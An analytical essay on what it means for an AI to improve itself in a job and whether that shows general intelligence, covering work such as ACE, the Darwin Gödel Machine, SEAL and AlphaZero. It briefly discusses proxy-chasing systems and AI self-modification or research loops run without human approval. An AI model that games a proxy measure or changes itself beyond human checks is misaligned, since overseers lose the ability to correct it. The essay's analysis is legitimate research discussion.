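Sutskever doubts that the models of the time could learn a job as the student would, because they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and does really well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models resemble the first, only more so, since companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. The idea is similar to Chollet's, that heavy practice at one thing can produce a high score without much ability to learn the next thing, though Sutskever, unlike Chollet,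 doesn't say that the two reach the same skill.

Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for the human advantage in seeing and moving, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning, and he thinks part of it is a reliable inner sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices mistakes at once and corrects them without waiting for an instructor's grade, and can drive after about ten hours.

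The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies and general observation rather than measurements. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in it, because his company is betting on a different way of training models, which he declined to describe. He expects it will take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) proposes dropping the word "general" altogether. It defines superhuman adaptable intelligence as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper proposes measuring progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of language models, is one of its four authors.

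They sort the older definitions by whether a system must be able to do its tasks from the start or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. They then ask whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that all of them fail. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no system with finite resources can perform strongly in every environment a computer could generate. They find the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it calls human abilities general when they are not. Chollet's has the same fault in their view, since he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". They say nobody can assess OpenAI's because the tests would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

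Goldfeder and colleagues argue against calling humans general, using examples such as chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best player who ever lived, but ordinary computers beat him easily. In their view, he only seems good because other humans are worse. They argue that people adapt very well, but mainly to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argued that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute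 anything computable. But nothing could meet their own standard of being good at every possible problem, so falling short of it is no great criticism of humans or of a definition based on them.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. The theorem says that no learning method beats every other when all possible problems count equally, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight. The formula also gives every agent a score, so it can be useful even if no agent comes near the maximum.

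Their own proposal has the problem they find in OpenAI's charter. Testers would still have to choose from an endless set of tasks, and the paper doesn't define usefulness. Speed is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't account for how much data a system needs. A system that learned to read leases in an afternoon by going through a million of them would be of little use to a law firm that has only 200.

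The proposal is more relaxed than most breadth definitions in that the system needn't be good at everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win, with one AI working out the shapes of proteins and another folding laundry. An AI therapist that knew no law could therefore qualify if it could have learned law instead. But it would have to be able to become better than human lawyers and therapists, so one that could only become as good as an ordinary clinician would fail.

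### Getting better in one job

In a separate essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), five months before he interviewed Sutskever, Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him. He rated their work at about five out of ten, but was more bothered that they didn't improve as an employee would, however much he adjusted their instructions. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

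Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child plays a note, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Patel imagined instead that each student gets only one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the written notes to the next student, who has to play a Charlie Parker tune from them alone. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became, and Patel thought users had no other way to teach language models. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, it did begin to make good suggestions for the next ones, but only until the session ended.

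This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, and podcast editing may depend on personal taste more than most work does. But the essay gives the slope idea a concrete standard. An AI video editor should understand the client's preferences, the channel and the audience as well after six months as a human editor would. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032.

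A system could meet that standard in video editing and never learn another job. Another system could learn the basics of any job within a day but never improve beyond five out of ten. Sutskever's 15-year-old would have to both learn new jobs and keep getting better at them, which may be why discussions of continual learning so often move between the two abilities without distinguishing them.

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, give a more theoretical reason for an agent to never stop learning. They argue that the world is vastly larger than any agent in it, so the agent can't store the right action for every situation. It does better to keep learning what it needs for its current part of the world, even if it forgets some of that later. More powerful computers won't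 remove the problem, because the world also contains other people and machines, which grow more complex at the same time.

A simple case shows how much an agent can gain by continuing to learn. The agent can remember only one number and must guess the right answer 1,000 times. The answer is 10 for the first 500 guesses and 20 for the rest. An agent that must settle on one number in advance might choose 15, which is off by 5 every time, for a total error of 5,000. Another agent also starts at 15 but moves halfway to the right answer after each guess. Its errors start at 5 and halve each time, then jump to 10 when the answer changes and halve again, for a total of less than 30. The rule that set the answers never changed, but the agent didn't have enough memory to store all of it. A therapist whose clinic starts to receive mostly teenagers is in a similar position.

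However, an agent could track its surroundings in this way indefinitely without ever getting better overall. Javed and Sutton show why an agent in a changing job may have to keep learning just to stay as good as it is, but the therapist in the original example also ends up better than it began.

### Whether the weights have to change

Not everyone agrees that AI has to learn on the job. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that data on white-collar tasks is valuable enough and easy enough to collect that companies should automate those tasks within about five years, even if all other progress in AI stopped. On this view, the developer trains the model broadly in advance and provides the details of each case in a long context window, so the model doesn't need to change its weights at work.

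Some readers of Turing's paper found learning machines paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation are supposed to be fixed. Turing answered that the basic rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser, temporary ones. Similarly, a model with fixed weights could learn by adding to its notes. A learning definition concerns whether the system's performance improves and the improvement lasts, regardless of where the system stores it.

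Whether notes and long contexts are enough depends on what the system has to learn. A 50-minute therapy session contains perhaps 7,500 words, so a year of weekly sessions with one client comes to fewer than 400,000 words. A context window of a million words would hold them all, and the model could consult every session when it replies. But a therapist with 20 sessions a week would fill the same window in under seven weeks. Long contexts may therefore work well for learning about one client but poorly for learning therapy from hundreds of clients.

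The usual remedy is to summarize the session, but Patel doubts that this works for experience that is hard to put into words. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. This happened even in programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is text. In therapy, a summary might record that a client went quiet but not the tone of voice that explained why.

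Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, largely agreed with Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay but thought it overstated the importance of learning on the job. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that a little extra training on examples would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He guessed that other weaknesses, such as confusion or difficulty acting over many steps, held the models back on most useful tasks. He also expected companies to make up for slow learning by training a model once on far more data than any person sees and then deploying many copies.

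Greenblatt also disputed Patel's claim that training by reward differs in kind from human learning. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that an AI could do the same. Current systems judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, likewise expected no single breakthrough. In the scenario, companies retrain their models every week and later every day, partly on data from real work, until a better method replaces this. The co-author gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel.

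Bricken and Greenblatt may well be right about what customers need, but regular retraining is self-directed only if the system, rather than the company's engineers, collects the cases, decides what went wrong and checks the new version. If the system does this, the improvement is self-directed even when the company supplies the computing power and the gains come in weekly batches.

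## What it means for a system to improve itself in a role

The claim that an AI therapist repeatedly improves its own performance in its role combines five conditions, and a system can meet some of them while failing others:

1. Its performance rises on new cases, such as clients it has not met before.
2. It directs the improvement itself, which means that it finds the fault, chooses the change and checks the result.
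3. It does this over several rounds, each building on the last.
4. It keeps the skills it already had.
5. It gets better at the role, not just at one task taken from the role.

The condition about new cases means that remembering old ones doesn't count as improvement. An AI lawyer that saved every corrected contract could return a perfect copy when the same contract came back, without being any better at handling a new one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates tests of whether an agent can retrieve what it stored from tests of whether its work improves. It argues that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

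Self-direction is the hardest condition to apply, because nobody improves without some information from outside. Therapists learn from clients how a treatment went, and teachers learn from exam results. A reasonable rule is that other people may report how a case turned out, but if they also explain why it failed or supply the right answer, they have done part of the work of improving. A trainee lawyer whose supervisor corrects every draft is learning, but relies on the supervisor to find the faults.

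The condition about roles matters because systems have already improved themselves at single tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but neither game is a role. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing improvement in a role, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, where it needs what it learned earlier. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in only 23.3% of the tasks. But five linked assignments are much less than a year in a job, and the scores alone don't separate what a system learned along the way from what it could do at the start.

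### One round in a tutoring system

Suppose an AI tutor teaches fractions to hundreds of pupils, and many of them add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. The tutor reads their working and sees that they added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. It then reviews its lessons and concludes that the mistake probably comes from teaching the rule for common denominators before pupils have any idea how big the fractions are. It decides to start with a picture of a strip cut into equal parts, so that pupils can see that 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 they began with.

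Next, the tutor has to test whether the change helps. It gives later pupils the old or the new explanation at random, and after a week it sets them all questions they have not seen. It also checks that they can still subtract fractions as well as before. If the new explanation does better, the tutor keeps it. Otherwise it drops the change and looks for another cause. The next round starts with the pupils who still fail.

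The check requires many pupils to be reliable. Suppose the old explanation works for 60% of pupils and the new one for 70%. If the tutor tries each on 20 pupils, the new explanation will do no better than the old one about 30% of the time. With 200 pupils each, that happens only about 2% of the time. A human tutor with a dozen pupils also has too few for a reliable check and usually has to rely on judgement.

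Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, gives a general formula for the effect of noise. Chojecki treats self-improvement as a loop in which something generates candidates, something verifies them and something updates the system. In simplified notation, the expected gain from one update is roughly:

gain ≈ ηA − ½η²B

Here η is the size of the change, A is how strongly performance responds to a change in the right direction, and B reflects the noise in the candidates and the check. If A is 1 and B is 4, a change of size 0.1 raises performance by 0.08, a change of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a change of 1 lowers it by 1. A system with unreliable evidence should therefore change itself in small steps.

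Chojecki reserves "AGI" for systems that sustain this kind of improvement autonomously across many different tests, so this is a learning definition. Chojecki presents no data for the theory. The verifier can be a person, so a positive gain doesn't show that the system directed its own improvement.

### Storing a lesson in notes

The tutor must store its new explanation to use it again. The easiest way is to write a note, which people can read, correct or delete, and which doesn't change the model's weights. But the model has to find and read the right notes each time, and a bad note can mislead it.

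Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system called ACE that keeps its notes as a list of short, separate lessons. The same language model attempts a task (as generator), works out what went right or wrong (as reflector), and writes new lessons (as curator). Ordinary software then adds the lessons to the list, along with counts of how often each has helped or harmed.

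They used separate lessons because a model that rewrites all its notes at every step can lose most of them at once. In one run of an earlier method, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email and other everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5%. The model updated its notes during the test without access to the right answers. It could learn from its attempts because it received feedback on whether its code ran. It had first practised on other tasks, and without that practice it scored 56.1%.

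ACE did less well where the model had no such evidence. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model had to judge its own work, but rose to 76.7% when it received the right answers. The notes worked the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the check. Although ACE improved from 67.5% to 78.5% without answers on another financial test, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and are biased as judges. An AI therapist that relied on its own opinion of its sessions could easily get worse.

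Notes can also interfere with earlier skills. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a rule for fixing one kind of programming error that later appears in the instructions for an unrelated kind, so it also measures how each new lesson affects other types of task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a successor to ACE that improves the procedure for writing the notes as well as the notes themselves. It reached a higher training score than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

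### Storing it in instructions and code

A lesson that applies to every case can go into the system's standing instructions or the code around the model. This code determines which tools the model has, how many attempts it makes and what it sees at each step. A change to either can improve or break everything the system does, so each change needs a broad and expensive test.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent rewrite its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It starts with one simple agent, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

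The software then runs 80 rounds. In each, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with low scores stay in the archive too, which mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that did worse than their parents.

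The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a test that requires changes to existing software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. When the first agent designed every change, progress soon tapered off, so the later rounds depended on the earlier ones.

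Some of the SWE-bench problems had also guided the search, so that result may overstate the final agent's ability. A second test, Polyglot, gives better evidence of performance on new problems. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, most of which the agents had never seen. The gain on the full set was about two-thirds as large as the gain on the 50 problems.

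One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a cost of roughly $13,000 for a full run with later models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites newer systems of this type that scored 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, but these used different models, so the higher scores don't show that their method of self-improvement is better. All of this improvement took place before the agent did any real work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. This is closer to learning on the job.

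### Storing it in weights

A lesson stored in a model's weights takes up no space in the context window, and it may include things that are hard to write down, such as the right tone with an anxious pupil. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. Software trains the model on these statements, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Statements that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model gradually gets better at writing material it can learn from.

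A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages. Training on the passages raised this to only 33.5%, while training on statements the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning from rewards, training on its statements gave 47.0%. Statements by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave slightly less, 46.3%. In a second experiment, another small model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had learned from rewards. But that test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

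When SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model learned before. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the idea to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. The forgetting happens because training adjusts the weights to reduce error only on the new examples.

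A tutoring model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show this. Suppose it estimates how many worked examples a pupil needs, predicting *a* for children and *a* + *b* for adults. Children need 2 examples, and the model has only taught children, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 0. Then it starts to teach adults, who need 4. Training on adults alone raises *a* and *b* equally, because both affect the prediction equally, and stops when *a* is 3 and *b* is 1. The model is now right about adults but predicts 3 examples for children. Training on a mixture of children and adults would have set both weights to 2, which is right for both groups.

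Developers often mix old data with new, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Another common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, although this works less well for large changes in skill. Transformer describes forgetting as sudden and complete, but SEAL's decline was gradual even though it had no special protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that tests each update for forgetting and rejects or scales down harmful ones.

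Learning in the weights has other drawbacks. SEAL has to train and test a model to judge a single set of statements, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage, and a therapy session doesn't supply one. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that safety reviews, tests and official approvals all apply to the old weights. An AI therapist that changed its weights every night might need a new approval every morning. The updating is feasible, though. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that trains a model on its experience in use and loads the new weights while the service keeps running.

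### Improvement that comes from elsewhere

A tester can separate self-directed improvement from the effect of a better model by running an agent's original and self-modified versions with both an older and a newer model. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent scored 20.0% with the older model and 19.0% with the newer one, while the agent that had rewritten its own code scored 50.0% and 59.5%. The new model alone added nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from the agent's own changes, which worked even better with the new model.

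Adaptation within one conversation doesn't meet the condition about new cases, because the changes are lost when the conversation ends. But the tutor shouldn't keep every such change, since one pupil's request for shorter sentences may not suit the next pupil. As *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, a system that learns from its users has to work out which situations each piece of feedback applies to.

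When developers tune a model, people choose what it should learn and supply the examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught one model several skills in sequence without losing earlier performance. Their method uses the model, when given an expert's demonstration, as the teacher for the same model without the demonstration. The improvement is not self-directed, because experts supply the demonstrations.

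Unlike self-improvement in a role, recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve the process that makes AI systems, so that each gain can help produce the next. It doesn't require the system to get better at any other role. An AI therapist could improve at its job for years without contributing anything to AI research. The two kinds of improvement overlap when the role is AI research, and partly in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a system that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself.

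That overlap disappears outside programming, since a better therapist isn't necessarily better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, although the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks, but it did nearly as well as the new agents after people adapted it by hand. The improved procedures also helped with a different task, grading mathematics solutions. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, and people still set the model, the tests and the method for choosing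 which agents to build on.

### Four hard cases

A spam filter that retrains itself every night doesn't meet the condition about roles, because sorting mail is one task. It usually doesn't meet the condition about self-direction either, because users find its faults by marking messages, and engineers decided in advance what kind of change it would make. It may meet the condition about new cases, since it has to catch messages it has never seen, but its performance won't rise if spammers adapt as fast as it does.

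Companies also improve products through automatic A/B tests, which show two versions to random groups of users and keep the better one. This check is more rigorous than any that most professionals do. But if staff write the versions, the product fails on self-direction because people find the fault and choose the change. If software produces versions at random and keeps the winners, no person directs the change, but the system still narrowly fails because it doesn't find a fault. The AI tutor that worked out why its pupils failed before testing a remedy would pass.

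The measure in an A/B test can also be wrong. A tutoring app that keeps whichever version holds pupils' attention longest may get steadily better at holding their attention while they learn less about fractions. *Learning through Discernment* cites a general finding that a system that pursues a substitute for the real goal eventually does worse at the real goal.

A therapy service whose staff choose the updates to its AI system could meet every condition except self-direction. The service, including its staff, improves itself, but the AI system doesn't. The case is harder if the system diagnoses its failures, tests its own remedies and needs the staff only to approve them. Human therapists have supervisors too, and being able to veto a change doesn't mean the supervisor came up with it. Whether the system is self-directed then depends on how much the staff's checking matters. If they approve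 nearly everything and the few changes they reject would have been harmless, the system is doing the checking, but if they reject half the changes because these would have harmed clients, the staff are doing it.

A system whose model has fixed weights still changes as its case file grows, and it could meet all five conditions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a system in *Learning on the Job*, using 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with four attempts at each. All three work for the company that makes the memory software. Without the case file, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With it, the model succeeded in 10.3% when it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it also received, after a failure, the correct actions compared with its own. With the same corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

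Mistral therefore improved more with corrections but directed less of the improvement itself, since the corrections located the fault and supplied the answer. It also repeated its successes less reliably with corrections. After solving a task once, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it had worked out the lesson itself. It kept most of its earlier skills either way. Of the 13 tasks it had solved without a case file, it could still solve 11 using its own lessons and 10 using corrections.

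The case file did not help with new tasks. By the time the models first attempted the later tasks, the file already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet their first attempts were no better than those of a model with no file. The models improved when the same tasks returned with the simulated customer wording things differently. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks had too little in common for lessons from one to help with another. A clinic's cases may have more in common, but this experiment can't show that the file would help there.

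Mistral did best of all, at 28.9%, when it read the case file that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. That is useful to a bank, but it wasn't self-directed improvement by Mistral, because Claude had learned the lessons in the file.

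## Whether improvement in one profession shows general intelligence

The case for calling the mediocre but self-improving therapist an AGI depends on three claims:

1. A profession such as therapy, law or teaching is open-ended and draws on most human mental abilities.
2. A system can't keep improving in such a profession by its own efforts unless it has a general ability to learn.
3. Generality lies in that ability, not in the stock of skills the system has at any moment.

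If all three claims are true, the therapist is AGI even while it makes many mistakes. Each claim is plausible but needs a qualification, and the qualifications change the conclusion.

### Whether a profession draws on most human abilities

Improvement at the whole job of a therapist probably does show general intelligence. A therapist in a consulting room uses nearly all of the ten domains in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues except mathematics. But an AI therapist may do only part of the job. In a chat-only service, it doesn't use vision or hearing, because it can't see the client's face or hear the pause before an answer. Document review is a much smaller part of a lawyer's job, in which the reviewer reads thousands of emails and contracts and marks each one as relevant to a lawsuit or not. Software could get better at this for years without advising a client, and few people would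 call it a lawyer.

A defender of the argument can reply that chat-only therapy limits how client and therapist communicate but not what they talk about. In one typed session, a client may bring up a redundancy, a custody battle and a new diagnosis, and the therapist has to understand all of them. In document review, a reviewer gives every document one of a few labels. The claim about abilities therefore holds for whole roles and, to a fair extent, for chat-only therapy, but not for document review.

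An employer can also narrow a role without renaming it, by sending the difficult cases to people. Suppose an AI therapist helps 60 of its 100 clients, but only 2 of the 20 hardest cases. If the clinic sends those 20 to a human colleague, the AI helps 58 of the remaining 80, and its success rate rises from 60% to 72.5% although it has learned nothing. Referring clients is a proper part of a therapist's job, but anyone who claims that an AI has improved in a role should say which duties and clients people still handle.

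### What AlphaZero could do without a general ability to learn

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved itself far beyond human play but stayed narrow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random play, without being shown any good moves. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss. But *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

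AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. The moves it explores most often get the highest values in a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give the true result, z. Training then changes the weights to reduce this error, which leaves out a small term that stops the weights from growing too large:

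error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The sum runs over the possible moves, a. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player lost, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second part shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to those from the search. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

The rules of the game make this possible. AlphaZero had "perfect knowledge of the game rules" and used it to simulate moves, recognise when a game had ended and score the result. It could therefore practise without an outside opponent, and it played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A therapist who holds 1,000 sessions a year would need 44,000 years to hold that many. AlphaZero also received an exact score as soon as each game ended. The rules never changed, so a position that was winning in the first hour was still winning in the ninth.

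Silver and colleagues also specified how to represent the board and every kind of move in each game, which gave 4,672 possible moves for chess and 11,259 for shogi. AlphaZero did not have to learn which moves were legal or what counted as a win.

A therapist has no such list of moves and must first decide with the client what would count as getting better, such as fewer panic attacks, a happier marriage or the courage to leave it. The result takes months to appear and may be due more to a change such as a new job than to the treatment. To improve at the whole role, a system would have to work out for itself much of what AlphaZero was given in the rules, and that seems to require a fairly general ability to learn.

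This reply mostly succeeds, but developers can make a profession more like a game. They could build simulated clients, score each conversation with a questionnaire and let the system practise millions of times. The system would get better, by its own efforts, at treating simulated clients, but any improvement with real ones would depend on how well the developers had understood real clients. So repeated improvement is evidence of a general ability to learn only to the extent that the system had to work out for itself what it could do and what counted as success.

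### Moving the system to an unrelated role

The claim that generality lies in the ability to learn has philosophical support. In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) argue that breadth grows out of depth. A system has depth if it can form new concepts, settle conflicts between them by giving reasons, and keep an identity over time that lets it explain why it changed its mind. On this view, a system that answers questions in every field may only be imitating intelligence, while an AI therapist that can explain why it stopped recommending a technique has at least part of the depth they describe. If Wang and Ji are right, a system with depth in one profession should be able to learn another, but they offer no experiment to show that breadth follows from depth.

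An ability to learn can be narrow. An AI therapist may improve through habits such as comparing what clients say with how often they miss appointments, and these won't help it find out why a contract failed. People readily assume that a good human therapist could have become a competent lawyer because they know a lot about what humans can learn, but they don't have this knowledge about a new kind of machine.

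Testing a system in a second profession can add strong evidence that it has a general ability to learn, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one in five candidate systems has this ability and the rest are specialists in therapy. The general learners have a 90% chance of improving at therapy, and the specialists have a 30% chance. If a system improves, the probability that it is a general learner rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. The same system is then tested in law, where a general learner again has a 90% chance of improving but a therapy specialist has only a 2% chance. If it improves there too, the probability that it is a general learner rises to about 97%.

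The original argument therefore needs an amendment. A system that repeatedly improves itself in one role is AGI only if the same system can also improve itself after people move it to an unrelated role.

"The same system" could mean a learning procedure or the network it trains. AlphaZero's learning procedure mastered three games with almost identical settings, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each. AlphaZero therefore transferred its ability to learn only if the system is the procedure. One sensible rule is that people may do for the machine what an employer does for someone who changes career. They may give it access to the new office and its files, explain the job, and tell it how its cases turned out, but they may not redesign it, choose its training data or write it a new scoring rule. AlphaZero fails under this rule even if the system is the procedure, because engineers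 had to supply the rules and the moves for each new game.

If a fresh copy with no memory of therapy also learned law, that would be good evidence of a general ability to learn, but it would not show that the copy could keep old skills while gaining new ones. A human therapist who retrained as a lawyer would not normally forget all about therapy.

The new role should also be quite different from the old one. Therapy and teaching both depend on noticing how a person reacts, so moving from therapy to tax law is a harder test than moving from therapy to teaching. A language model will have been trained on a great deal of legal text and may do respectable work on its first day, so its rate of improvement is more informative than its initial performance.

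The amended claim is a one-role definition only in that the system need hold just one job at a time and need not yet know any other. The system is general because of the range of jobs it could learn, so the definition again requires breadth, now in what the system can learn. This definition is close to Nilsson's educable system and Sutskever's eager student, except that the system must also direct its own improvement.

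Testing one extra role may not be enough either. A system that could learn half of all roles would pass a test in one randomly chosen role half the time, but would pass tests in five only about 3% of the time. A system that could learn 90% of roles would pass all five 59% of the time. Requiring every role would be unreasonable, since no person could learn them all. A handful would be enough if someone other than the developer picks them.

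### Breadth without learning

If improvement in one role isn't enough to show general intelligence, breadth may not be enough either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person on any subject for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

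Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge had only 20 sentences to choose from at each of 50 turns, the list would have to cover 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real machine with the same abilities would have to work out most of its answers, so broad performance is still decent evidence of intelligence in practice. Block's example is about what the word "intelligence" means. Wang and Ji similarly object that, if intelligence is only a matter of function, an elaborate lookup table could qualify.

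Block's machine is usually used as a counterexample to definitions that look only at performance, but it is also a problem for some definitions based on learning. The machine chooses each line from a list according to the whole conversation so far. If the judge teaches it a new card game, the list will contain a conversation in which a bright pupil learns the game. A longer list could cover two years of therapy sessions and imitate a therapist who steadily improves. A definition that requires only a rising score would count this machine as a learner, but one that requires self-direction would not, because the programmers wrote every improvement in advance and nothing in the machine finds faults or checks remedies.

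A more realistic case of breadth without learning would be an AI tax lawyer that beats every human lawyer on the day of its release and never changes. If 5% of the rules it relies on change each year, the chance that all ten rules in a ten-rule case are still in force is 60% (0.95¹⁰) after one year and below 8% after five. An AI therapist that never changes would have the same problem whenever a new trial shows that a standard technique does harm.

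The frozen lawyer could still do most of its tax work if it were allowed to look up the current law and read new statutes in its context window. But it would have to work out a statute's consequences again in every case, and it couldn't look up things nobody has written down, such as how a particular tax office treats borderline claims.

The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, favours breadth definitions. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He seems to have kept his general intelligence, though we wouldn't expect him to take up law after the surgery and get better at it. Breadth without lasting learning may therefore be enough for general intelligence at a given moment, but it isn't enough for a profession, where the work goes on for years and the clients, evidence and rules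 change.

### The role of AI researcher

AI research could be an exception to the need for a second role, because it produces better AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would shorten the wait for each new model. If the later models are also better therapists and lawyers, improvement in one role has spread to the others.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how far their models had progressed in this role. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of it. "Leads" means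 that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The highest level on the scale requires an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use with no human involvement. This is self-directed improvement without the approval step, and Claude had not reached it in any of the work Anthropic measured. The 26% also measures Claude's share of the work, so if the tasks it leads are mostly routine, its share of the progress towards better models is less than 26%.

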